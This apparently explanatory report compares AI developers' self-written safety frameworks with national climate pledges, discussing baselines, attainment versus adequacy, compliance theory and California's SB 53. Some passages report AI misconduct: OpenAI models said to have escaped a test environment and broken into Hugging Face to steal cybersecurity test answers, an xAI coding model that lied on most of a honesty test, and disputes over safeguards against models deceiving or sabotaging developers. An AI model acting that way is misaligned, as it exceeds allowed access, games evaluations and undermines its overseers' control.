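# Comparing AI developers' safety progress when each sets its own baseline and targets

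## Pledges that each actor writes for itself

Companies that develop the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models publish voluntary safety commitments. They promise to test new models for dangerous abilities, to guard them against theft and misuse and, in some cases, to hold a model back if they cannot make it safe enough. Each company writes its own commitments and chooses which risks to cover, how much risk to accept and what to compare its models with, so readers cannot easily tell which of two companies promises more.

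Countries' climate pledges raise the same difficulty, which people have worked on for much longer. Under the 2015 Paris Agreement, nearly every country has written its own pledge to limit greenhouse gas emissions. The pledges differ in form, in how much they demand and in their baseline, the reference point from which a country measures its progress. Trackers, which are outside bodies that rate such pledges or the conduct behind them, have spent more than fifteen years developing ways to compare them. Only some of those methods carry over to AI developers.

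### Pledge and review

The parties to the *Paris Agreement*, a treaty under the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), share the goal of holding global warming to well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels and pursuing efforts to limit it to 1.5°C. Each party writes its own climate pledge, called a nationally determined contribution (NDC), as the treaty does not divide the necessary work among countries. The UNFCCC secretariat records each NDC in a public registry.

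Negotiators tried two other designs before the Paris Agreement. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding emission limits through international bargaining, but only for developed countries. The Copenhagen Accord of 2009 let countries pledge whatever they chose, and some pledges were too vague to understand. *Paris Agreement* (Bodansky, 2021), an introduction for the UN's library of international law, places the Paris design between the two. Countries decide what to pledge but follow common rules for reporting on their pledges. A country must submit a nationally determined contribution (NDC) and pursue domestic measures aimed at achieving it, but it has no legal duty to succeed.

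The system therefore relies mainly on reporting and review. Every two years, each country reports its emissions and the information others need to follow its progress. Technical experts examine the report, and other governments then discuss it. Every five years, the parties take stock of their collective progress and submit new NDCs, each of which should go further than the last. In *Alternative Metrics for Comparing Domestic Climate Change Mitigation Efforts*, the economists Aldy and Pizer (2016) call this kind of system "pledge and review", in which countries make unilateral commitments, review one another's, perhaps adjust their own, and later pledge again.

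Participation is high. The UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), a draft text from the COP31 climate summit in Antalya, counted 167 parties with new NDCs by 18 November 2026 and 140 first transparency reports. It put expected warming at around 2.6°C if countries carry out their plans in full, down from more than 4°C in some projections made before Paris. The draft has no formal standing because the EU, the UK and several climate-vulnerable countries rejected the presidency's proposed pact in the final hours (Carbon Brief, *COP31*, 2026). Even so, the figures show that most countries can follow the procedure while their combined pledges still miss the goal.

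### The forms a pledge can take

The oldest form of climate pledge is a percentage cut from a past year's emissions. Under the Kyoto Protocol, developed countries measured their cuts from 1990. Other countries promise a cut from a forecast, usually a business-as-usual projection of emissions without new action. Brazil, Indonesia, Korea and South Africa did so after the Copenhagen climate summit. More recently, Liberia aims to be 64 percent below business as usual by 2035, according to UNDP, the UN's development agency. China and India have preferred targets for emissions per unit of gross domestic product (GDP). PWOnlyIAS's *UNFCCC Synthesis Report* summarises India's pledge as a 45 percent reduction in that ratio from its 2005 level by 2030. Many pledges also contain policy goals with no emissions figure. India wants half of its electricity capacity to come from non-fossil sources, and Liberia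 plans to add 200,000 hectares of protected areas.

The form of a pledge affects how much a country may emit, as an invented example shows. Suppose a country emitted 100 million tonnes in 2005, expects to emit 150 million in 2035 without new policy, and expects its economy to double between those years. If it promises to go 30 percent below its 2005 level, it may emit 70 million tonnes in 2035. If it promises to go 30 percent below the forecast, it may emit 105 million. If it promises a 30 percent cut from 2005 in emissions per unit of GDP, it may emit 140 million, which is more than it emitted in 2005. A promise to build wind farms can't be converted into an emissions figure without modeling the energy system. Aldy and Pizer argue that comparing pledges like for like requires economic tools to translate them into common terms.

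The pledges have become more alike in form. The secretariat's review, UNFCCC (2024), found economy-wide targets in 81 percent of parties' pledges and a growing number of absolute reduction targets. A year later, 89 percent of the countries with new pledges had economy-wide targets, according to Down To Earth's *Global emissions curve is bending downward*. But Germanwatch's *A Primer on Nationally Determined Contributions 3.0* notes that the second generation of pledges often covered different gases and sectors and omitted details about baselines.

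### The Seoul commitments

AI developers came closest to a round of pledges in May 2024, at a summit in Seoul. Sixteen companies from the United States, China, the Middle East and elsewhere agreed to a common text, the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and four more joined later. "Frontier" here means general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced existing ones.

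Each signatory agreed to publish a safety framework, its policy for assessing and reducing severe risks from its models, before the next summit in February 2025. The framework was to set thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable unless the company reduced it, and to describe what the company would do on reaching one. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) highlights the strongest clause, a promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards cannot keep the risk below the threshold.

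The companies set the thresholds themselves, which is the main way their pledges resemble an NDC. The Seoul text calls for input from trusted parties, including governments where appropriate, but lets a company define a threshold by a model's capabilities, its estimated risk, its safeguards or the setting in which people use it.

Twelve companies had published frameworks by December 2025: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, compared their contents in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

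| Element | What the developer sets out | Frameworks that include it (of 12) |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Abilities that would pose a severe risk and call for new safeguards | 9 |
| Model weight security | Protection against theft of the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model | 11 |
| Deployment mitigations | Measures against misuse of a model in service | 12 |
| Halting deployment | Conditions under which the company will not release a model | 9 |
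| Halting development | Conditions under which it will stop building one | 8 |
| Capability elicitation | Testing designed to bring out the most a model can do | 7 |
| Evaluation timing | When and how often tests take place | 9 |
| Accountability | Internal and external oversight | 12 |
| Updates | How the company will revise the policy | 12 |

Every framework covers oversight and revision, but fewer include the parts an outsider would need to tell when the company must act. METR counts three with no capability thresholds, although the Seoul text permits other kinds of threshold.

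The contents also vary within each row. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) observes that most frameworks concentrate on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and autonomous behaviour by models. Cohere's, however, covers issues such as malware and discriminatory outputs. Baselines differ too. OpenAI's threshold for biological and chemical weapons concerns how much a model helps a novice beyond the tools available in 2021, while Google DeepMind's corresponding threshold concerns the harm a model adds to a world without generative AI. The wording is often loose. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which assessed all twelve against 65 criteria, found commitments so vague that outsiders would struggle to tell whether a company had kept them.

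Eight of the twenty signatories had not published a framework of this kind by the end of 2025. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Of the other two, IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no framework in mid-2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a graded scorecard of nine developers. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of China's leading developers, had not signed.

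Developers that have published safety policies revise them at their own pace. METR's *Published company policies* shows nine versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy between September 2023 and late 2026, including five numbered 3.0 to 3.4. The Seoul text requires a company to explain a change of approach publicly but, unlike the Paris Agreement, includes no expectation that each version will go further than the last. The Future of Life Institute found that four leading developers had weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally.

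California's SB 53 now requires major developers to publish a framework and follow it, although the Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that each company chooses its own standards. TensorFeed reports that OpenAI and Anthropic each now keep a voluntary policy and a separate compliance document. Anyone rating them therefore has to decide which of the two to treat as the pledge.

### What a tracker asks

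A tracker first records what the actor promised and the baseline from which it counts. It then judges how demanding the promise is, which requires a benchmark that the actor did not choose. The Climate Action Tracker, for instance, compares countries' pledges with what the Paris temperature goal would require. Finally, the tracker checks what the actor has done. These three questions need separate answers because a company can keep a weak promise in full, or break a strict one and still take more precautions than its competitors.

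Measuring what an actor has done is harder than it sounds, because outcomes also change for reasons unrelated to anyone's intentions. Aldy and Pizer define a country's effort as a deliberate departure from its status quo, made with the intent to reduce emissions. A fall in emissions caused by a recession would not count. They propose four tests for any metric of effort:

- **Comprehensive:** it captures everything the country does to cut emissions and excludes changes with other causes.
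- **Measurable:** it rests on things that others can observe, such as emissions or energy prices.
- **Replicable:** analysts can recreate it from the original inputs and public information.
- **Universal:** it applies to as many countries as possible.

Metrics that do well on one test tend to do worse on another. Emission levels are easy to observe almost everywhere, but they reflect economic luck as well as policy. The cost of a country's climate policies is closer to what economists mean by effort, but it can't be observed directly, and estimates of it depend on models and assumptions. Aldy and Pizer found no metric that did well on all four tests and recommended using several together, much as economists use more than one statistic to judge the state of an economy.

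Aldy and Pizer wrote about countries, but their tests conflict in the same way when applied to AI developers. A count of published frameworks is measurable and replicable, and it covers every company. It is far from comprehensive, since a framework may change nothing about how a company works. A company that judges internally whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable could consider much more, including unpublished test results and security arrangements, but outsiders cannot observe most of that evidence or repeat the assessment.

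### Where the analogy is weak

Climate trackers can add up emissions because emissions have a physical unit, and no choice of metric would make this possible for AI safety. Mongabay India's *As global emissions start to drop, UN warns acceleration on climate action* (2025) reports the UN's calculation that, with the pledges of 113 parties, global emissions would reach 48.9 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent in 2035, about 12 percent below 2019. Analysts can compare that total with the temperature goal and calculate the shortfall. In AI safety, by contrast, a failed bioweapons test at one company and stolen model weights at another cannot be added together. The Seoul text also has no shared limit like the 2°C one, and leaves each company to judge which risks are intolerable.

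The lack of a total also makes an average less informative for AI safety. One country's extra emissions cuts can make up for another's excess, because a tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect wherever it is emitted. But caution at eleven AI companies may do little to offset a dangerous release by a twelfth, so a tracker's average score for the industry could improve while the largest risk stayed the same.

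Other differences concern cooperation. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes AI development as faster than climate change, with more varied actors and more immediate competitive stakes. *Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025) is more pessimistic about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad human-level ability. Countries have reason to cooperate on climate once the damage becomes visible and they have dealt with one another repeatedly. The essay argues that in a race to AGI those conditions are absent or arrive too late, and that the reward for abandoning cooperation is enormous. If that is right, pledge and review is weakest at the review stage, which relies on actors responding to one another over several rounds, but companies' promises are no harder to compare.

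Most existing writing on climate lessons for AI deals with institutions and strategy. Perlo's *After Paris* (2025) draws lessons from the UN climate conferences for future AI summits. The World Economic Forum's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (2026) draws on emissions trading, in which regulators cap total emissions and companies trade permits under the cap. It suggests that permit revenue could pay for audit capacity in emerging economies. *Notes from the other existential risk* describes how climate campaigners wrongly saw China as obstructing progress, and warns against repeating the mistake. Josephine Schwab, who leads a research team on AI safety governance, recommends legally binding capability thresholds and agreements whose parties would lose a lot by leaving.

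Most work on measurement is on the AI side. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, runs a Seoul Commitment Tracker and found in February 2025 that most of the original sixteen signatories had not fully met their promise. No published tracker appears to apply the full set of climate methods to AI developers, so parallels between the two fields are inferences unless a named source draws them.

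## Keeping a promise and doing enough

An outsider can measure a developer's safety record by attainment, which is how fully the developer met its own commitment, or by adequacy, which is how far its commitment or conduct meets the needs of the common goal of safety. A company that promises to run one test on each new model, and runs it, has full attainment even if the test misses most of the danger.

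### The reward for promising less

A score that measures only how much of its promise a developer keeps gives developers a reason to promise less. Suppose a developer can deliver eight safety measures in a year, and independent experts think twelve are necessary. The table shows the developer's score under three different promises. In the last row, the developer does only what it promised, though it could have done more.

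| Measures promised | Measures delivered | Attainment | Adequacy (of 12 needed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 80% | 67% |
| 8 | 8 | 100% | 67% |
| 4 | 4 | 100% | 33% |

The safeguards in the first two rows are the same, but the row with the more modest promise scores 20 points higher. The third row gets the full score with half the work.

Even a sincere developer has reason to promise less when it is scored against its own targets, because it rarely knows in advance how much it will manage. Suppose it is equally likely to deliver six, eight or ten measures and gets no extra credit for exceeding a promise. If it promises ten, its score will average 80 percent. If it promises eight, the average rises to 92 percent, and if it promises six, it is certain of 100 percent. The gap is larger if a tracker records only whether the developer kept its whole promise, because it has a one-in-three chance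 of delivering ten measures but is certain to deliver at least six.

The arithmetic holds only if a promise has no effect on what the developer delivers. If promising ten led its staff to deliver nine instead of eight, the bolder promise would improve safety but lower the developer's attainment by ten points.

### What a high compliance rate can hide

Political scientists argued over the same problem in the 1990s, when they studied whether states keep their treaties. One group, the "managerial school", observed that states generally comply although other states seldom punish those that don't. Its members concluded that enforcement matters little, and that consultation, technical help and openness are better ways to deal with breaches. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, accepted the record of compliance but rejected the conclusion.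 Their argument has four premises:

1. States choose their treaties from a very large set of possible ones.
2. They seldom put effort into negotiating agreements that they expect the parties to keep breaking. Existing treaties are therefore mostly ones that states find fairly easy to keep.
3. Treaties differ in depth, meaning how far they require states to depart from what they would have done anyway.
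4. Where each state would gain by cheating while others comply, the temptation to cheat grows faster with depth than the benefits of the treaty do. Deeper treaties therefore need heavier punishment to hold.

If most treaties were shallow, we would expect high compliance with little punishment, so we can't conclude from the record that states would also comply with demanding treaties without enforcement. Downs and colleagues compare judging treaties by compliance to judging school orchestras by their wrong notes. An orchestra that has cut its rehearsals can still avoid mistakes by choosing easier music.

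They illustrate the fourth premise with a model of two countries that would each charge a 100 percent tariff if they had no treaty. To protect a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 percent, each country need only threaten to suspend cooperation for two periods. Even a threat to suspend it forever can't sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent. The exact figures depend on the model's assumptions, but larger cuts require larger punishments.

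The historical evidence is suggestive. The first US-Soviet agreement on strategic arms froze the number of land-based missile launchers at roughly the existing level. Most of the cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals came before states ratified the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that required them. In world trade and European integration, where cooperation did deepen, enforcement grew stronger too. The great powers repeatedly broke the exceptionally ambitious naval treaty they signed in Washington in the 1920s.

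Downs and colleagues also acknowledge cases that don't fit their argument well. Treaties at the end of the Cold War made deep cuts in missiles and conventional forces without provisions for enforcement, although the Soviet system was collapsing and the cuts might have happened anyway. They concede that their argument "fizzles" if few important agreements give the parties an incentive to cheat. Depth is hard to measure because nobody can observe what a state would have done without the treaty. They suggest estimating this from the situation at signing or the earlier trend, but call both estimates crude.

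No source here applies the argument to AI developers, but the first two premises seem to fit them even better than they fit states. A company can write its safety framework alone, while a state needs terms that other states will accept. The fourth premise is plausible too, since a company that delays a model may lose customers to rivals that don't. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, said the policy had created enormous pressure to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities, because finding them could have required a very costly slowdown (Gallagher, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*). He did not think this had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements.

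A kept promise still has value of its own, because other people rely on it. If one company says it will hold back a model until it has secured the weights, a competitor may feel able to wait as well, and a government may decide that it doesn't need a rule. A developer that promised ten measures and delivered eight has the same safeguards as one that promised and delivered eight, but it has left others counting on two measures that don't exist. Even an undemanding promise helps people plan if it is clear and kept. Downs and colleagues object to treating compliance with shallow agreements as evidence about deeper ones, not to shallow agreements themselves. A tracker therefore has good reason to publish attainment, as long as it publishes adequacy separately.

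### What became of companies' climate targets

Many of the climate targets that companies set for themselves have passed their deadlines. In *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025) followed 1,041 firms with targets that expired in 2020. They used the firms' reports to CDP, which collects companies' climate disclosures, and included only targets that ran for more than three years and covered most of a firm's direct emissions or those from the energy it bought.

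By 2021, 633 firms (61 percent) had achieved their targets and 88 (8.5 percent) had failed. The other 320 (31 percent) had stopped reporting on their targets without reaching them. Jiang and colleagues say these targets "disappeared".

An attainment score depends heavily on whether it counts firms that stopped reporting on their targets. Among firms that reported a final outcome, 88 percent met their targets, but only 61 percent of all the firms that had set targets are known to have met them. Some of the missing firms had replaced their targets with more ambitious ones for later years. Others had probably given up. Jiang and colleagues used disclosed emissions to work out the results for firms that had promised an absolute cut and then stopped reporting on it, and found that 63 percent of these firms would have missed their targets.

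The media reported on only three of the 88 firms that missed their targets, and all three had admitted the failure in their own sustainability reports. On average, firms that missed their targets saw no significant drop in share price, media sentiment or environmental ratings compared with firms that met them. Yet firms' media sentiment and environmental ratings had improved when they first announced their targets. Firms could therefore benefit from announcing a target even if they later missed it.

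In these conditions, firms had little reason to promise less, because the incentive in the worked example appears only when somebody checks the outcome and the result matters to the company. Closer checking could also encourage firms to drop their targets. Jiang and colleagues found that targets disappeared more often in countries with carbon pricing or mandatory environmental disclosure, and suggest that firms under pressure may prefer abandoning a target to missing it. Alternatively, they suggest, firms elsewhere may overstate their success.

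Jiang and colleagues found no link between how ambitious a target was and whether it failed. An earlier study of carbon targets, *The Effect of Target Difficulty on Target Completion* (Ioannou, Li and Serafeim, 2016), found that firms with harder targets completed a larger share of them, although the effect was weaker where firms offered financial incentives. Hard targets may draw out more effort, or firms may set them when they already have the means to meet them. These comparisons between firms can't show what would happen if the same firm promised more, and they come from a setting in which firms faced few consequences for missing a target. Still, they are a reason not to assume that a company with high attainment set itself an easy task.

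### One text for sixteen companies

AI companies have also made identically worded promises, which makes it easier to compare how well each company kept them. In 2023, the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from fifteen companies, and Apple joined in 2024. The commitments include testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting model weights and publishing safety information. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the text into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all sixteen companies.

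Two researchers independently made each of the 480 judgements. They agreed on 76 percent, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. The team accepted only evidence that the companies had published by the end of 2024, so the scores depend on what the companies disclosed as well as what they did.

| Company | Indicators met (of 30) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 25 | 83% |
| Anthropic | 24 | 80% |
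| Google | 23 | 77% |
| Microsoft | 22 | 73% |
| Amazon, Meta | 20 each | 67% |
| IBM | 16 | 53% |
| Nvidia, Salesforce | 15 each | 50% |
| Cohere | 13 | 43% |
| Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 11 each | 37% |
| Apple | 4 | 13% |

The average was 52 percent. Companies did worst on the security of model weights, where they averaged 17 percent and eleven of the sixteen scored zero. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did best in this area, each meeting two of the three indicators. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a company may have good reasons to keep its security arrangements secret. Companies also scored low on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, averaging 34 percent, which is harder to explain because a reward scheme works better when people know about it.

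Because all the companies signed up to the same commitments, none could raise its score by writing easier ones. This removes most of the differences in how much the commitments demand, but some remain. The first group of signatories made promises about models more powerful than the industry's best at the time, while the second group's promises covered models more powerful than each company's own best. The same commitment could also require very different amounts of work from different companies. The average score for labelling AI-generated sound and images was 92 percent, partly because companies that made no models for generating them received the points automatically. But some companies that largely don't develop models lost points for not describing how they protect model weights.

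A shared text can also be shallow in the sense Downs and colleagues describe, requiring little that the signatories would not have done anyway. Every company met the indicator for reporting its models' capabilities, which it already had commercial reasons to advertise. The first seven signatories averaged 69 percent and the next eight averaged 45 percent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments better matched the first group's business practices. If so, part of that group's lead reflects practices it would have had without signing. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies say what they changed because of a commitment, since the public record rarely shows it.

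Self-written safety frameworks reintroduce differences in strictness. If one company keeps 90 percent of a short, undemanding framework and another keeps 70 percent of a long, strict one, a reader can't tell from the percentages which is more careful, and perhaps not even which is more reliable, because it is easier to catch a company breaking a precise promise. Gallagher describes an August 2025 framework in which xAI ruled out deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later, xAI released a coding model that had lied 71.9 percent of the time. The company said the limit did not apply to coding models.

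Google had promised new evaluations whenever an update brought a "material increase in performance". In February 2026, it released a version of its Deep Think system that more than doubled an earlier model's score on a reasoning test. Google told the Midas Project, the watchdog group, that its existing evaluations still applied, and later said it had run more. Both companies had an answer, but critics had a much stronger case against xAI because its limit was numerical. An attainment score would therefore tend to favour vague promises as well as small ones.

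### When a company's own rules become law

California's SB 53 requires major developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so failing to meet their own commitments can have legal consequences. The law took effect in January 2026 and applies to frontier model developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue. Their frameworks must address catastrophic risks, such as AI-assisted weapons of mass destruction or a model that escapes human control. According to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, they must also cover subjects including how the company secures unreleased model weights and governs its internal use of models.

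*Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, as reproduced by Public.Law, penalizes a developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". It also penalizes developers that fail to publish required documents, fail to report serious incidents, or make prohibited false or misleading statements. The penalty depends on severity, up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue.

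On paper, this exposes a company with a stricter framework to more liability. If each missed measure counts as one violation, the developer that can deliver eight measures could owe up to $2 million after promising ten but nothing after promising eight, even though its safeguards would be identical. Gallagher argues that Anthropic has already responded to this incentive. The compliance document it published shortly before the law took effect defined tiers of risk but attached no binding safeguards to them, while its more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy stayed voluntary. This is consistent with Gallagher's argument, though a company could have other reasons to keep a legal document separate from a policy it revises often.

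In practice, a company may risk little by writing a strict framework. A $1 million fine is small for OpenAI, which Gallagher says investors valued at $730 billion. A company can also change its framework before violating it, and a strict framework may bring benefits with customers or regulators that outweigh the legal risk. The ban on misleading statements applies however strict the framework is. Companies therefore have an incentive to promise little in their frameworks, but it is probably weak, at least while fines stay low and the state rarely seeks them.

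A legal minimum would limit how weak a framework could become. In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to require developers to strengthen their cybersecurity and to monitor models during training and testing (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, warned that smaller developers would struggle with the cost if such rules came to cover more companies. Others doubt that legislators can write good technical standards. Gallagher cites the policy analyst Dean Ball, who has defended SB 53's flexibility on the grounds that the technology is changing too fast. Gallagher proposes that an independent body write the standards under government supervision, as happens in accounting.

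### The disputes over OpenAI

The first public test of SB 53 came in February 2026, when the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own rules with a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's main safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, sets "High" and "Critical" levels for dangerous capabilities, and GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model the company rated High for cybersecurity. The Midas Project said this rating required safeguards against the model deceiving its developers or sabotaging their work, and that OpenAI had not put them in place.

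OpenAI replied that those safeguards were necessary only if a model could also operate independently for long periods, which it believed this one could not. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the company called its framework's wording "ambiguous" and admitted that it had no definitive test of such autonomy. It relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgement. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, thought the wording was clear and that OpenAI had either not followed its plan or not updated it in time. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the episode especially embarrassing because the law requires so little. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

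In a more serious case that July, two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open-source AI, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. OpenAI had promised to halt development of any model at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards. In Nolan's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models* (2026), several experts said the models appeared to have reached that level. Johnston agreed but pointed to a possible loophole. The definition refers to flaws "of all severity levels", and the flaws in this attack might not have been severe enough. OpenAI did not answer the question directly and promised a technical report. In August, it said an upcoming model, Astra, had reached a critical threshold, and it paused some internal work on Astra until it had stronger security.

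The Midas Project's next allegation, in September, concerned the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI had published in May to meet the requirements of SB 53. In it, OpenAI promised to assign each new model one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers, including loss of control. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, found no such tiers in the safety reports for three later releases, GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI said that it was "confident" it had complied and that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. OpenAI had assessed the models under that older framework, but the Midas Project objected that it has no category for loss of control.

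Outsiders could check the September dispute more easily than the February one. Anyone could look for a tier in a safety report, whereas judging GPT-5.3-Codex required interpreting the framework and using a measure of autonomy that OpenAI itself did not have. Neither dispute settles whether the models were safe enough, because OpenAI's precautions could have been sufficient or insufficient whether or not it published every tier.

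California opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident in August and subpoenaed OpenAI in late September, according to *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026). The state sued the company in San Francisco on 16 November, according to *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026). The caption of the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53's penalty clause. As of early December 2026, the Midas Project's allegations do not appear to have led to a fine for breaking a self-written framework.

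The lawsuit involves both kinds of judgement. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public by assuring it of strict control and constant oversight during testing, which concerns whether the company kept its promises. It also alleges that OpenAI developed its models without the safeguards "necessary to adequately protect the public". This second claim concerns whether OpenAI did enough, and the company could not defeat it merely by showing that it had followed its own framework.

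## Choosing the baseline

Whether an actor meets its target and whether that target is adequate both depend on the baseline. An actor that writes its own pledge usually chooses the baseline too, and every baseline makes some actors look better than others.

| Baseline | What the actor counts from | Whom it tends to favour |
|---|---|---|
| Past year | Its own record in a year such as 1990 | If the year is early, actors that have improved since then for any reason; if it is recent, actors that have put off improving |
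| Peak | Its own highest level, past or future | Actors whose figures are still rising |
| Forecast | What it expects to happen without new action | Actors that expect fast growth, or say they do |
| Earlier product | Its own previous model | Developers whose last model did badly, and those that release in small steps |
| Rivals' products | Models that others have released | Developers that release after someone else has |

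Countries measure progress against past years, peaks and forecasts. AI developers often compare a new model with their previous one or with rivals' models, although some safety frameworks also name a past year as a baseline.

### Past years

The Kyoto Protocol's base year is 1990 because that was the latest year with available data when governments negotiated the UN climate convention in 1992, according to *Comparability of Developed Country Mitigation Efforts* (2009), a policy brief by the think tank C2ES, then called the Pew Center on Global Climate Change.

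Aldy and Pizer see an advantage in a baseline year before the negotiations, such as 1990, because countries could not raise their baselines by emitting more during the talks. But they consider 1997 equally plausible, since very few countries had meaningful climate policies before the Kyoto conference that year. Their figures for all greenhouse gases up to 2012 show how much the choice between 1990 and 1997 matters.

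| | Change since 1990 | Change since 1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | −32% | +12% |
| United Kingdom | −25% | −17% |
| European Union | −19% | −14% |
| United States | +5% | −5% |
| Japan | +13% | +4% |
| India | +143% | +88% |
| China | +230% | +149% |

Measured from 1990, Russia looks like the world leader in cutting emissions. Its emissions fell because its economy was drastically restructured after the Cold War, and most of that fall was over by 1997. With a later base year, Russia drops from first place to fifth, while the other six countries stay in the same order. The change also turns a rise in United States emissions into a fall. A tracker can test any ranking by changing the base year, and should distrust a position that depends on one particular year.

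According to C2ES, if every country has to cut by the same percentage from an early base year, those that have already reduced their emissions have less left to do, whether the reductions came from policy or a shrinking economy. It says a recent base year "wipes the slate clean", so countries get no credit for acting early and no penalty for waiting. Formulas for countries' fair shares can similarly reward past delay. The choice of base year made little difference for Switzerland, whose emissions had hardly changed between 1990 and 2005.

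The end date also affects the comparison. In a C2ES example, country A starts in 2005 at 10 percent above its 1990 emissions and country B at 20 percent above. If both must be 25 percent below 1990 levels by 2020, A has to cut by 2.3 percentage points a year and B by 3. If both must be 40 percent below by 2030, the yearly cuts are 2 and 2.4 points. The later target is deeper, but spreading the cuts over more years makes the two countries' yearly efforts look more alike.

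### Peaks and forecasts

In November 2025, China promised to cut its net greenhouse gas emissions by 7 to 10 percent from their peak by 2035, but did not say how high the peak would be. As Climate Action Tracker's *2035 NDC* (2025) points out, nobody can know that until after the peak has passed. Some analysts thought China's carbon dioxide emissions might have peaked in 2024, while others expected a further rise in 2025. Climate Action Tracker estimated that the pledge meant a cut of 5 to 10 percent from the 2024 level, and the Center for Global Sustainability at the University of Maryland estimated 6 to 10 percent.

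Uncertainty about the peak makes the target uncertain too. If emissions peaked in 2024, a 7 percent cut from the peak is also a 7 percent cut from 2024. If they peak 2 percent higher, the same target allows 0.93 × 1.02, or about 95 percent of the 2024 level, a cut of only about 5 percent. Each extra tonne in the peak year allows at least 0.9 tonnes more in 2035, so a country that measures its cut from a future peak gains leeway if its emissions grow before then. China may not need that leeway. Climate Action Tracker describes it as a country that tends to set targets it can exceed, and China had met two of its 2030 targets early.

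Outside estimates of what the pledge means in tonnes also differ. In December 2025, Climate Action Tracker estimated China's 2035 level at 13.7 billion tonnes, excluding land use and forestry, based partly on China's separate target for non-fossil energy. On a later page, it converts the emissions target to 14.4 billion tonnes. The gap is about 5 percent, as large as the smallest cut the pledge might require.

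Türkiye has pledged that in 2035 it will emit 466 million tonnes less than a business-as-usual projection of 1,109 million, a 42 percent reduction that leaves 643 million tonnes. But it emitted only 483 million tonnes in 2023, so the pledge allows a rise of 33 percent. The Center for Global Sustainability's *2035 NDC Assessment* (2026) calculates a 31 percent rise from a second dataset and notes that Turkish emissions had been falling since 2021. *Türkiye Submits Its Second Nationally Determined Contribution to the United Nations*, from Türkiye's Directorate of Climate Change, calls the target the highest possible level of mitigation.

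That is hard to reconcile with Climate Action Tracker's *2035 NDC* (2026), which projects that Türkiye will emit 551 to 641 million tonnes in 2035 under existing policies, excluding land use and forestry. The pledge allows 694 million on the same basis, so Türkiye could abandon some of those policies and still meet it. Türkiye has not explained how it built its forecast, beyond naming the 2018 emissions inventory as the source, and has deferred the details to a report due by the end of 2026.

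Measuring against a past year penalises a country for economic growth, while a good forecast separates the effect of climate policy from everything else that affects emissions. Aldy and Pizer accept that in theory this makes a forecast the more comprehensive measure of effort. But a government that sets both the goal and the forecast has an obvious incentive to forecast high, according to an article in the magazine Resources. It may also revise the forecast later, which changes the emissions level it has promised even if the percentage target stays the same.

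Bias is hard to prove because honest forecasts can also be wrong. Aldy and Pizer compared forecasts published in 2000 with actual emissions in 2010 and found errors large enough that a country could credibly claim a more favourable baseline. They suggest recalculating the forecast afterwards, using what happened to the economy and leaving out the effects of climate policy. That would remove some of the effect of luck, but estimating what the policies did still takes a model and judgement.

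### Converting pledges to a common year

King and van den Bergh (2019), in *Normalisation of Paris agreement NDCs to enhance transparency and ambition*, recalculated the pledges of some 165 parties as changes from a single recent year. They worked in four steps:

1. They sorted the pledges into four types: a cut from a past year, a cut from a forecast, a cut in emissions per unit of GDP, and a list of projects with no emissions target.
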